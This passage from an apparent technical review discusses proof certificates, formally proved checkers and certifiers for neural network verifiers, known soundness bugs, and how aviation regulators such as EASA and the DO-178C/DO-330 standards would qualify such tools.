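A second method removes lemmas that a proof doesn't need because its contradiction holds by a large enough margin. In the example with 3.5, the sum h1 + h2 is at most 3, and a violation needs 3.5. If the input region had allowed x1 to reach 1.4 and a lemma had tightened this to 1, the proof could do without that lemma in its last step, because 1.4 + 2 is still below 3.5. The method starts with the lemmas that contribute least to the contradiction and keeps removing them as long as the contradiction still holds.

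The table gives averages for four of the six benchmarks, before and after applying both methods. It includes only queries that every version of the tool could solve, so the largest proofs are missing.

| Benchmark | Proof vectors | Solving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 s → 295 s | 66 s → 7.8 s |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 s → 93 s | 14 s → 2.6 s |
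| Handwritten digits | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 s → 1,583 s | 1,633 s → 266 s |
| Chatbot | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 s → 14.9 s | 5.9 s → 1.0 s |

Checking a proof is simpler than verifying a network, but it isn't always quick. For the handwritten-digit network, which has seven layers of 250 neurons, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them. The researchers had already divided each query into nine easier ones, one for each possible wrong answer.

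Removing the unused lemmas also solved the memory problem on ACAS Xu. With the first method alone, no query ran out of memory, and the tool settled 151 of the 180 queries instead of 123. The other 29 reached the five-hour limit. The leading tools in the 2026 competition settled every ACAS Xu query in under two minutes, but they did not produce proofs. They also ran on much faster hardware, since Isac and colleagues used a single processor and no graphics card, but the methods also account for part of a gap this wide.

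The choice of benchmarks is another sign that proof production is still limited. The researchers included every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scaled reasonably well, but found only four. The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks in its regular track alone.

### Trusting the checker

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that computes in floating point. It avoids division, which makes its arithmetic more stable, but a rounding error could still make it accept a vector that isn't a valid proof, and so could a bug in its code.

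Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, therefore wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover in which a developer can write a program and then prove statements about it. They wanted to prove that whenever the checker accepts a proof, the query has no counterexample. By 2024 they had proved the core of this, leaving the rest for later. The 2025 version, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025), reports a full proof.

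Checking proofs this way is slow. In the 2024 version, the Imandra checker took about 106 seconds per proof, roughly 2,000 times as long as the 0.05 seconds Marabou's own checker took. At the same ratio, an average ACAS Xu proof from the table would take more than a day to check, or about five hours after minimization. A manufacturer that verifies a controller once before deployment could wait that long for a few queries, but the delay would be a burden for a company that retrains its network every week. The new checker also lacked support for lemmas, which Marabou's proofs depend on heavily. Isac and colleagues still listed that support as future work in November 2025.

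Gokavarapu also wants checkers to work with exact fractions, so that rounding can't affect the result. The verifier may still search using floating-point arithmetic, as long as the multipliers it exports are fractions that pass the check exactly. It would often have to adjust its multipliers before exporting them, because rounded ones rarely cancel perfectly. The paper also proves that with d variables, d + 1 nonzero multipliers are always enough for a contradiction, which limits the size of each leaf's proof but not the number of leaves. These are theoretical results with small worked examples, so they don't show how exact checking would perform on a large network.

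Another approach is to reuse checkers written for other purposes. *PICID* (2025), a proof-producing verifier, converts Marabou's proofs into Alethe, a proof format for SMT solvers. The checker compares the proof with the query written in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for those solvers. The conversion has to supply multipliers for the variables' bounds, which Marabou leaves out, and justify each split and lemma. Because other solvers use the same format, more people have a reason to test the checker. Users still have to trust the translation of the network into SMT-LIB.

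### Proofs from the fast tools

Marabou did not enter the 2026 competition, and none of the thirteen tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected mentions proof certificates. The strongest entrants combine bound propagation on graphics cards with branch and bound, so the tools users are most likely to choose offer the least evidence for their "unsat" verdicts.

Bound propagation derives each bound by combining linear inequalities, so a tool such as α,β-CROWN already computes the numbers that a Farkas proof needs. However, it doesn't save them in a form that another program can check. Gokavarapu argues that verifiers could export this information.

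The volume of data makes it difficult to produce and check proofs for a verifier that runs on a graphics card. The card is fast partly because it works on many sub-problems at once and quickly discards what it no longer needs. Writing out a proof for each sub-problem would slow it down, and a checker on an ordinary processor might take far longer than the verifier did. Single precision is another obstacle, because a checker that repeats the calculation exactly may find that a bound computed as just above zero is below zero, and reject the proof.

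NeuralSAT, which also uses a graphics card, organizes its search like an SMT solver, so it should be well suited to producing proofs. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, discussed proofs as future work. NeuralSAT's developers have since published a paper on generating and checking proofs, which Ladner and colleagues cite as part of a growing area of research.

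Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, try to make the proof smaller by making the network smaller. They use CORA, another competition entrant, which can merge neurons with similar ranges and replace them with an interval that contains all their possible effects. The resulting abstract network allows every output of the original and possibly others, so if it has no counterexample, neither does the original.

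For example, suppose the constant in the two-neuron network is 5. The second neuron's output always lies between 0 and 2, so a verifier could remove that neuron and allow any value in this range instead. The network's output is then at least 3 − h1, which is at least 1 because h1 is at most 2. One part of the proof shows that the range from 0 to 2 covers every value the second neuron can output, and the other shows that the smaller network meets the specification. With the constant 3.5, the smaller network's lower bound would be −0.5, which is too low for a proof, so the verifier would have to put the neuron back.

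Marabou can already supply the second part, and the paper adds a method for proving the first. To save time, Elboher and colleagues attempt a proof only after a run without proof production has returned "unsat". Any verifier can do that first run. They present this as work in progress and leave the evaluation for later, so it isn't yet clear how much smaller the proofs would be. If CORA has to keep most of the neurons to stay precise enough, the reduction could be small.

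Isac and colleagues expect proofs to be harder to produce for tools that rely on linear relaxations, because each relaxation needs its own justification. For ReLU, the justification is fairly simple once the input range is proven, since a fixed formula then gives the triangle relaxation. Transformers contain operations such as softmax and multiplication, and the checker would need a proven rule for each.

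### Which errors a checker would catch

A sound checker would reject any proof for the SoundnessBench queries that have hidden counterexamples, if it had the right network and specification. It would also have rejected any proof of a false verdict caused by the Gurobi fault behind Marabou's perfect score in 2023, because it accepts an answer of "infeasible" only with valid multipliers.

The average-pooling bug is a harder case, because it made the verifiers analyze a different network from the one in the file. If the checker took its equations from the verifier, it would accept a valid proof about the wrong network. To catch the bug, the checker would have to build the equations from the network file with its own code. Users would then have to trust this code too, and code that reads every type of layer is much longer than code that adds up inequalities. Specifications raise the same problem,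 because a checker that reuses the verifier's parser will repeat its mistakes.

Exact checking also prevents only some rounding problems. It would expose the backdoor that Zombori and colleagues hid from MIPVerify, because the backdoor works in exact arithmetic and the counterexamples exist there. It would not have helped with the networks that Murray altered, whose certificates were correct for the mathematical network but false for the network as it actually ran. Isac and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers assume an ideal mathematical version of the network, and proof certificates depend on the same assumption. A checker also cannot detect that a specification permits something dangerous.

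### Proofs in the competition

Ladner and colleagues name proofs for "unsat" verdicts as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. Requiring these proofs would remove the main weakness of the scoring, which is that the organisers depend on one tool to refute another. SobolBox could not earn points for "unsat" verdicts based on sampling, and ACT would need proofs to support its perfect result on the vision transformers.

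The organisers would first need a common proof format for bound propagation, zonotopes and mixed-integer solvers, and a checker that can handle all three. They would also have to pay for the extra computing time, and they already describe renting machines as expensive. If they required proofs for every benchmark now, most of the best tools would lose nearly all their points for "unsat". They could more realistically start by giving extra credit for proofs on small networks such as ACAS Xu, for which Marabou has produced them.

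## Can the verifier itself be proved correct?

A proof certificate covers a single verdict, so the verifier must produce a new one for every query. Researchers have also tried to prove once, for all networks, that a verifier never issues a false certificate. Such a proof adds no running time and leaves users no files to store or check.

The proof has to cover three things. The mathematical rule for each layer type, such as the triangle relaxation for ReLU, must never exclude a value that the layer can produce. The algorithm must combine these rules correctly, for example by checking both halves when it splits a problem in two. The code must implement the algorithm correctly. Developers usually prove only the rules, by hand, in the paper that introduces the tool. As Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, implementations often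 modify the rules to make the program faster or more precise, and the original proof does not cover the changes.

### Checking the rule for each layer

*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small programming language for writing these rules. Describing DeepPoly, a widely used bound propagation method, takes 13 lines in this language, compared with thousands of lines of C in an existing implementation.

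The developer first declares what the verifier records about each neuron. DeepPoly records two numbers, l and u, and two linear expressions in other neurons. The neuron's value must always lie between the two numbers and between the two expressions. The developer then writes a rule for each layer type that computes the output neuron's record from the records of its inputs. For an unstable ReLU, the upper expression is the sloping top side of Ehlers's triangle.

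A companion tool, ProveSound, checks each rule with an SMT solver. The solver looks for numbers that make the input records correct but put the layer's output outside the bounds the rule gives. If no such numbers exist, the rule is sound.

Suppose a developer forgets the constant in the triangle's upper line and writes h ≤ uz/(u − l). For l = −2 and u = 2, this becomes h ≤ z/2. At z = 2 the neuron outputs 2 but the rule allows at most 1, so the solver can refute the rule. Without this check, the mistake would produce a false certificate for the two-neuron network with the constant 1.9. The faulty rule gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, so the verifier would report that y is at least 0.9, when its true minimum is −0.1.

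### What the size bound means

A rule has to work for networks of any architecture. ProveSound therefore builds a symbolic network, a fragment that contains only the neurons the rule reads, with unknowns in place of their weights, values and records. For the ReLU rule, the fragment has one input neuron and one output neuron. The proof assumes nothing about how the fragment connects to the rest of the network, so it applies wherever that fragment occurs.

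For layers that combine many neurons, the user must set a maximum size. Singh and colleagues used 10 inputs for pooling layers and 2,048 for fully connected and convolutional ones, and measured how running time grew as the size increased to 8,192. The proofs cover networks with any number of layers, as long as no layer exceeds the limit. A 3-by-3 pooling window fits within 10 inputs, but a 4-by-4 window has 16 and would need a new proof. A rule that works with 10 inputs would probably work with 16 too, but the existing proof doesn't guarantee it.

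The researchers wrote rules for five activation functions that existing methods did not support, using six existing bounding methods. The solver proved each of these 30 rules in 0.2 to 5.3 seconds. They also planted random bugs in the rules, and the solver exposed them in under 0.9 seconds. (Their timings for two new methods are less reliable, because the same numbers appear in two tables under different layer types.)

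A sound rule can still be very loose. For example, one rule covers HardSwish, a function that equals its input above 3. When the input ranges from −4 to 4, the rule's upper line reaches 32 at an input of 4, where the true value is 4. The rule is still usable because it also includes a constant upper limit of 4.

Rules for sigmoid and tanh are harder to check because the solver may have no procedure that is guaranteed to settle them. Rules with loops are difficult because the number of steps depends on the network. DeepPoly, for example, repeatedly replaces each neuron in an expression with its bounds until only inputs remain. The developer has to supply a statement that stays true after every step, and ProveSound checks it. If the statement is too weak, ProveSound can reject a sound rule, but it won't accept an unsound one.

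### Rules proposed by a language model

Once a program can check rules automatically, it matters less who writes them. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses a language model to propose rules in ConstraintFlow. A second model repairs candidates with syntax errors, and ProveSound then accepts each rule or returns a counterexample. A cost function measures how far each rejected rule is from being sound, and the closest one goes into the next prompt with its counterexample. This repeats until the model finds a sound rule or runs out of attempts.

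Their main example is HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and a straight line in between. ProveSound would reject a rule that used the natural first guess for the upper bound, the line that joins the two ends of the graph, as in the triangle for ReLU. For inputs from −4 to 4, that line is at 0.875 when the input is 3, but HardSigmoid is already 1 there.

Gu and colleagues chose this function because they knew of no sound DeepPoly rule for it, although the ProveSound paper had listed such a rule months earlier. They report that the accepted rules are about as precise as handwritten ones for common functions, and that the system found precise rules for functions that had none. A mistake by the language model can waste time or produce a loose rule, but it cannot make a correct checker accept an unsound rule. Vibecheck, the competition verifier written with a coding agent, has no comparable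 check on its rules.

### A certifier proved down to its code

ProveSound checks a description of the rules, not the program that applies them. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) proved a certifier's program correct in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They wrote it in Dafny, a language in which developers state what each piece of code must achieve and an SMT solver proves that it does. This is the program that uses exact fractions, which Murray later tested for rounding problems.

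The program compares the gap between two classes' scores with L·ε, as Murray's method does. The researchers proved that the L it computes is never too small, and that whenever the program certifies an input, every input within ε of it gets the same class.

To find L, the program needs the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a distance. ReLU never increases distances, so multiplying these factors gives a valid limit. The usual way to estimate a factor, the power method, approaches it from below. Gram iteration, which the researchers used instead, approaches it from above. Take a layer that doubles one input and leaves the other unchanged, so that the correct factor is 2:

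| Iterations | Power method, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Both methods are accurate after two iterations, but if L is even slightly too small, the program can certify an input that is not robust.

An earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues used the power method, and its code had not been proved correct. Tobler and colleagues found three further faults in it. In one, the certifier added 0.000000001 to a length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero, which made L too small for layers with tiny weights. They exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubling those in the next, which leaves the true L essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58, but the researchers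 found adversarial examples for 8,682 images that it had certified.

The old tool also certified any output whose scores were all equal, for every ε, although an exact tie is the least robust output possible. The third fault was rounding, which could reduce L to 0 and make the tool certify everything. A proof of the mathematical method would not have revealed any of these faults.

The proved program certified 95.74% of the MNIST images at ε = 0.3, 0.02 percentage points less than the old tool on the same network. Computing L took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, mostly because the program uses exact fractions. After that, each image took about 8 milliseconds.

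The proof assumes several standard mathematical facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which the researchers stated as axioms rather than proving in Dafny. These facts are well established, but Dafny doesn't check axioms, so it would accept a mistyped one. The program also handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, the constants that most networks add at each neuron. The researchers say that adding biases would be straightforward.

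The largest assumption is that the network runs in exact arithmetic, which is why Murray could refute some of the program's certificates. He proved the theory behind his improved method in Rocq, a theorem prover, but his Python program has no proof. A user therefore has to choose between proved code for an idealized network and unproved code for the network that runs. Murray used AI tools to develop both the proofs and the program. Rocq checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, so he could focus his review on the definitions, axioms and theorem statements, but the Python code has no such check.

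### Proving that no piece goes missing

The Dafny certifier never splits the input region, so it avoids the step in which a branch-and-bound verifier can lose part of that region. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) studies that step in VeRAPAk, a verifier that cuts the input region into boxes and passes them to other tools, which try to prove each box safe or find a counterexample.

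Cutting each side of a 10-by-8 rectangle into four gives 16 boxes. The researchers proved in Dafny that this splitting procedure always returns the right number of boxes, that the boxes lie inside the original region without overlapping, and that their volumes add up to the region's volume. They also proved that splitting must eventually stop, because floating-point numbers cannot get arbitrarily close together. That guarantee has little practical value for images. By the paper's formula, a region with 784 inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1, allows up to 116,816 rounds of halving, so a time limit will almost always end the run first.

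The proof covers a 400-line Dafny model, while the verifier itself is written in Python. To compare the two, the researchers ran the Python functions on 100,000 generated regions and checked the results against the conditions proved for the model. They found no violations.

The model uses real numbers, while Python uses double-precision numbers, so small differences remain. If Python cuts the range from 0 to 1 into ten pieces by this procedure, it computes 0.6 as the end of the sixth piece and 0.6000000000000001 as the start of the seventh. This gap is harmless because no double-precision number lies inside it. The tests allow small differences so that rounding does not cause false alarms, but this also lets some real errors through.

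Comparing volumes is a poor test for images in particular. The region around a digit image with ε = 0.1 has a volume of at most 0.2^784, or about 10^−548, which double precision rounds to zero. A direct comparison would therefore pass even if half the boxes were missing. The tests also count the boxes, which would catch missing boxes but not a box of the wrong size.

### One definition for running and proving

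VeRAPAk's developers had to compare two versions of the same procedure. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework designed to avoid the second version. Developers use it to build neural networks in Lean, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. They define the network once, as a graph of operations, and Lean can interpret that graph with real numbers to give the mathematical network, with 32-bit floating-point numbers to give the rounded one, or with intervals to give bounds.

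Most verifiers read an exported file, which may treat padding at an image's edge differently from the original program or omit a branch that did not run during export. George and colleagues write that the result of verifying such a file "is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation". TorchLean makes each array's dimensions part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible dimensions. TorchLean can also import results from outside verifiers and check them against its own graph.

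TorchLean supports many modern components, including attention. It also runs on graphics cards, but the proofs do not cover the code for them, which the researchers label an unverified boundary. TorchLean therefore specifies what a computation on a graphics card should produce without proving that the card produces it.

### Which known bugs would these proofs have stopped?

ProveSound would probably have missed the average-pooling bug, because its pooling rule takes a list of neurons and bounds their average. The buggy code did that correctly but chose the wrong neurons, since it moved the window by the wrong distance, or stride. A proof in Dafny or Lean could have caught the bug if it compared the bounding code with a definition of pooling that includes the stride. TorchLean is well suited to this because it uses the same definition to run the layer, but someone would still have to write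 the proof for the pooling rule.

Neither ProveSound nor VeRAPAk would have caught the Gurobi fault behind Marabou's false certificates. When a rule calls an outside solver, ProveSound assumes that the answer is correct, and VeRAPAk assumes the same of the tools that check its boxes. The Dafny certifier avoids the problem because it doesn't call a solver when it runs. In TorchLean, the solver would have to provide evidence that Lean can check.

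VeRAPAk's proof covers only part of the lost-piece example from the first section. It rules out a cutting procedure that returns only the left half, but in that example the tool cut the square correctly and then put only one half back on its list. None of the paper's three theorems states that the main loop keeps every box it receives, and a loop that dropped boxes would still terminate.

The Dafny proof accounts for rounding errors only in the certifier's arithmetic. The proofs for ProveSound and VeRAPAk use real numbers throughout, so they don't cover rounding in the verifier or the network. TorchLean can express both kinds of rounding, except on graphics cards.

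### What users still have to trust

Even with a complete proof of the code, users must still trust other software. Dafny relies on an SMT solver to check the proof and on a compiler to produce executable code. ProveSound is an unverified Python program that uses the solver Z3. A newer compiler turns ConstraintFlow rules into working code, so developers no longer have to rewrite them by hand, but ProveSound checks only the rules, before the compiler translates them. Many other people use these solvers and compilers, so a serious bug in them is more likely to be found than one in a specialized verifier.

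People also have to read the theorem, because a proof that a program meets its specification is worth little if the specification leaves out biases that the real network has or describes a different kind of pooling from the one it uses.

None of the tools in this section entered the 2026 competition, and no one has proved the code of a leading verifier correct. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. Verifying α,β-CROWN would mean proving a large program that runs on graphics cards and calls commercial solvers, then updating the proof whenever the developers change the code. That effort is easier to justify for a proof checker like the one in Imandra, which is much smaller and changes less often. Once proved correct, the checker can also check verdicts from any verifier that produces proofs in its format.

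## What follows from a false certificate, and what do regulators require of the tool?

People who trust a false certificate believe the network can't make a certain mistake, so they may cancel other checks that would have caught it. The network makes the same mistake with or without the certificate.

### From a certificate to an accident

Companies that build safety-critical systems often have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. For an unmanned aircraft, the broad claim might be that it stays clear of other aircraft, and a narrower one that its neural network always advises a turn when an intruder is close ahead. Guidance such as the University of York's *Verification of the learned model* lets developers verify a network with tests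 or formal methods, so the evidence for the narrower claim could be a certificate.

If the certificate is false and the engineers cite it in place of the simulated encounters that would have covered the same situations, the network enters service with the fault still in it. If an encounter or an attacker later produces the bad input, the network advises no turn. An accident follows only if no other safeguard, such as a remote pilot, the other aircraft's warning system or a fallback controller, prevents it.

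Suppose, for illustration, that tests miss one in 10 faulty networks and the verifier wrongly certifies one in 50. If their errors are independent, one faulty network in 500 gets past both. Without the tests, one in 50 gets through. That is ten times as many as with both methods but still fewer than with tests alone, so replacing tests with a verifier can look like progress.

However, a verifier's errors are rarely independent. If a manufacturer used a layer affected by the average-pooling bug in all its products, the verifier might repeatedly certify faulty networks, and tests would be the only remaining check.

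None of the studies of verifier errors described so far reports an accident traced to a false certificate. This is weak reassurance, because aviation regulators have only recently begun to consider neural networks for approval, starting with uses where a failure would do limited harm. If an accident happened, investigators could expose a false certificate by running the network on the input it had received, provided the aircraft had recorded it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) already includes data recording in its guidance on AI, partly for accident investigations. The three work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace.

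### How aviation grades a tool

Regulators in Europe and the United States accept DO-178C as the standard for aircraft software. Its companion DO-330, published in Europe as ED-215, covers tool qualification, the process by which a regulator accepts that engineers may rely on a tool. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains that a tool needs qualification when it automates, reduces or eliminates a process and nobody verifies the tool's output. EASA (2026) applied the same principle to tools that use AI.

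The required evidence depends on how much harm a failure of the aircraft software could do and on what a fault in the tool could lead to. Together they determine a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The table follows Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*

| Software level and effect of a failure | Tool could insert an error into the aircraft software | Tool could miss an error, and engineers use its result to cut other checks | Tool could miss an error, and engineers cut no other checks |
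|---|---|---|---|
| A, catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B, hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C, major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D, minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The extra demand at levels A and B comes from how DO-178C combines checks. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, compares the checks to a series of filters, each of which may catch errors that the others miss. When engineers use a tool's result to justify skipping another check, they remove one filter, so they need more confidence in the tool.

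For TQL-5, the tool's users write down what they need it to do, then test it in their own working environment to show that it does it. They don't have to examine its internal design. TQL-4 also requires a description of everything the tool does, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool matches the description. Pothon explains that if a supplier can't provide the documents for TQL-4, a manufacturer can still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but may then use the result only for the check that the tool itself performs.

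### A sound method in an unsound program

DO-333 is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. According to Cofer, it requires the underlying method to be sound, which engineers usually show by citing peer-reviewed papers. The program that implements the method falls under tool qualification instead. Cofer opposed stricter demands on formal tools, arguing that they would discourage engineers from using the tools.

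Most neural network verifiers would meet this requirement easily. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou all implement methods with published soundness arguments, yet all three have issued false certificates. The requirement would exclude SobolBox, which bases its "unsat" verdicts on sampling, and the conformal prediction mode in NNV.

It is less clear whether the method must also account for rounding. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) draws on the avionics industry's experience with formal methods and concludes that soundness should cover floating-point computation. Most leading verifiers don't meet that standard. A regulator may also have to explain soundness, since the organizers of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science center, noted that most practicing engineers do not understand it well.

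### A neural network verifier under these rules

The committees wrote these standards for conventional software, so applying them to a neural network verifier takes some interpretation. Because engineers can check a "sat" verdict themselves, they should be able to use any verifier to look for faults without qualifying it.

For an "unsat" verdict, the verifier's required qualification level depends on how the engineers use the verdict. If they cite the certificate only for the requirement it covers and keep all their other checks, the last column of the table applies. If they use it to skip other checks, such as some of the tests on the finished software, the middle column applies, and the verifier would need TQL-4 at levels A and B.

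This distinction makes little difference at present, because regulators and industry are starting with networks at lower levels, and both columns require only TQL-5 at levels C and D. Engineers could therefore use a certificate to justify dropping a whole category of tests, with no more evidence about the verifier than if they had kept every test. The table allows this because failures at these levels do less harm, and regulators can still ask for more evidence in individual cases.

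Tests for TQL-5 could catch some of the bugs described earlier. A careful user would build small networks with the same types of layers as the real one, plant hidden counterexamples in them and check whether the verifier certifies any of the networks. If the networks included the right pooling layer, this could have exposed the average-pooling bug. But the experiments by Zhou and colleagues showed that a verifier can pass such tests even if it loses many of its sub-problems.

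Outside software is another weak point. According to Pothon, DO-330 requires a review of a tool's interfaces to external components only at TQL-1 and TQL-2, and only TQL-1 requires tests of every external function the tool uses. A commercial solver such as Gurobi would presumably count as an external component, so a verifier could meet every TQL-5 objective without anyone examining the solver that settles its hardest queries. A fault involving Gurobi was behind Marabou's unsound results in 2023.

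Qualifying a proof checker would avoid much of this difficulty. If a qualified checker confirms each proof, the verifier's output has been verified, and the verifier may not need qualification. In a report for NASA, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated this option for a model checker, a program that proves properties of conventional software designs. Marabou's proofs could be used this way once the checker proved correct in Imandra fully supports them. The fastest verifiers do not yet write out proofs, so their users would still have to qualify the verifier.

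### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The comment period closed in March 2026, but in September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will link the general standards to existing aviation regulations. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that it would follow in 2026, but it had not been published when Ryan wrote.

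In the meantime, EASA assesses applications individually, using a series of concept papers as guidance. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) read this guidance as favoring formal methods, both for managing the training process and for verifying the deployed network. Bezzecchi and colleagues more cautiously describe them as one of several emerging techniques that EASA is exploring. They also quote EASA as saying it will initially accept no machine learning components at levels A or B. In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

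Industry and regulators are also working on a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee planned to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The standard is now due on 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft. The first issue will cover networks that learn from labeled examples and do not change after deployment, and only up to level C.

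Formal methods have some place in the draft, since EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) announced a video about their use in it. The August 2025 overview does not mention them, so it does not show how much a certificate would count. Certificates would most obviously be used to verify the trained network. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) described what this stage required at the time. Developers would have to show that training had introduced no unintended behavior, including for inputs between the training examples and for small disturbances. They would later have to show that the version on the aircraft keeps the trained network's properties, which would involve number formats, compilers and the order of additions.

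The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early project in which Collins Aerospace developed a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. To open discussions with the FAA, Collins submitted information about the network's design, training and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention a formal proof among this evidence.

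The FAA is also concerned that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the deployed system. The agency expects requirements based on six characteristics. One, sensitivity, is how much the output changes when the input changes, which is close to what a robustness certificate covers. Others, such as expected error and level of confidence, are statistical and would need other evidence.

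*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) is an FAA report on a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024. It evaluates verification methods and ways to limit the damage when a network fails, including run-time assurance, which monitors a system while it operates. The report recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

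Carmakers take a similar approach to tools. Under ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, they must assess whether a tool's error could affect safety and how likely they are to notice it, and they need more evidence about the tool when they could easily miss the error. For neural networks in general, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers assessing robustness with formal methods and defines properties such as stability and reachability. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate and robust but does not prescribe formal proof. In aviation, the Act works mainly through the sector's own law, which Article 108 of the Act amends. NPA 2025-07 is part of EASA's response to the Act.

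### The ForMuLA project

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on an industrial network in a joint project called ForMuLA and reported on it in April 2023. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, and maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. The competition's benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts, described earlier, comes from this use case.

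The project checked stability, robustness and monotonicity. Cofer uses the first two terms differently from most verification researchers. He uses "stability" for small disturbances around known inputs, which is close to local robustness, and "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the network's intended operating range. A safety case that cites a "robustness" certificate should therefore state which property the verifier proved.

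Ideally, each property would hold for every possible input. In a related paper, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) made the problem manageable by replacing each global property with many local ones, defined around the points of a test dataset. They combined abstract interpretation, the family of techniques that includes bound propagation, with simulations that search for counterexamples.

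These local proofs do not cover the inputs between their regions. The researchers left it to later work to determine how closely the local checks approximate the global property. A safety case that cited these checks as proof that the estimate is always monotonic would be wrong even if the verifier's results were all correct. Maintenance staff could then rely on an unverified estimate and leave a worn bearing in service.

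EASA and Collins Aerospace's project summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, concludes that formal methods can help meet several of EASA's certification objectives, but it does not discuss false certificates. The project also used statistical methods, for example to assess data quality. It recommended no particular tool and found that the tools needed to scale better and apply more widely. Its results fed into MLEAP, a larger EASA research project on approving machine learning applications.

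### A second verifier

A manufacturer can require two verifiers to agree before it accepts a certificate. Cofer considered this arrangement for model checkers and answered "Probably" to the question of whether either tool would still need qualification.

Two verdicts are much stronger evidence than one only if the tools fail for different reasons. The average-pooling bug caused errors in both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT because they shared a library. Tools with separate code can still share a solver or an assumption that the network runs in exact arithmetic. If the engineers wrote the wrong specification, both tools will check the wrong property.

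A second verifier may also return no verdict. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, PyRAT earned credit for 396 fewer "unsat" verdicts than α,β-CROWN, so it left at least a fifth of α,β-CROWN's "unsat" verdicts unconfirmed. A company that requires two verifiers needs a plan for these queries, such as splitting the region into smaller ones or keeping the tests that the certificate would have replaced.

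### Safety margins

Engineers can also prove a stronger property than they need, for example that an aircraft keeps 600 meters away when 500 would be enough. If the verifier's bound is wrong by less than 100 meters, the aircraft is still safe. This margin protects against small errors, including most rounding errors on ordinary networks.

A margin offers little protection against a verifier that skips part of its work. The size of the error depends on what the tool left out, so no fixed margin is large enough. For example, the tool in the first section that lost a piece of the square could also have "proved" y > 0.3, although the true minimum is −0.1.

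### Monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor checks the system during operation and switches control to a simpler fallback when it detects danger. It does not depend on the verifier, so it can prevent an accident even when nobody has noticed that the certificate is false.

Cofer described a collision avoidance demonstration of this type. A neural network and a backup planner each proposed a flight plan. The monitor predicted the intruder's path and the aircraft's path under each plan, assessed the risk of a conflict and selected a plan. The demonstrations included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. Using a defective network directly tests what should happen after a false certificate.

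The monitor has to detect the problem early enough for the fallback to help, and the fallback has to be safe on its own. Both may also depend on the same information as the network. If the intruder's reported position is wrong, the monitor will predict the wrong path too. If a camera network misses an obstacle, a monitor that uses only the network's output will miss it too, so it would need a separate sensor such as radar.

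Some monitors instead warn when the network receives an input unlike its training data. They are less useful against false certificates, because a counterexample inside a small certified region can look almost identical to an ordinary input, so the monitor may not flag it.

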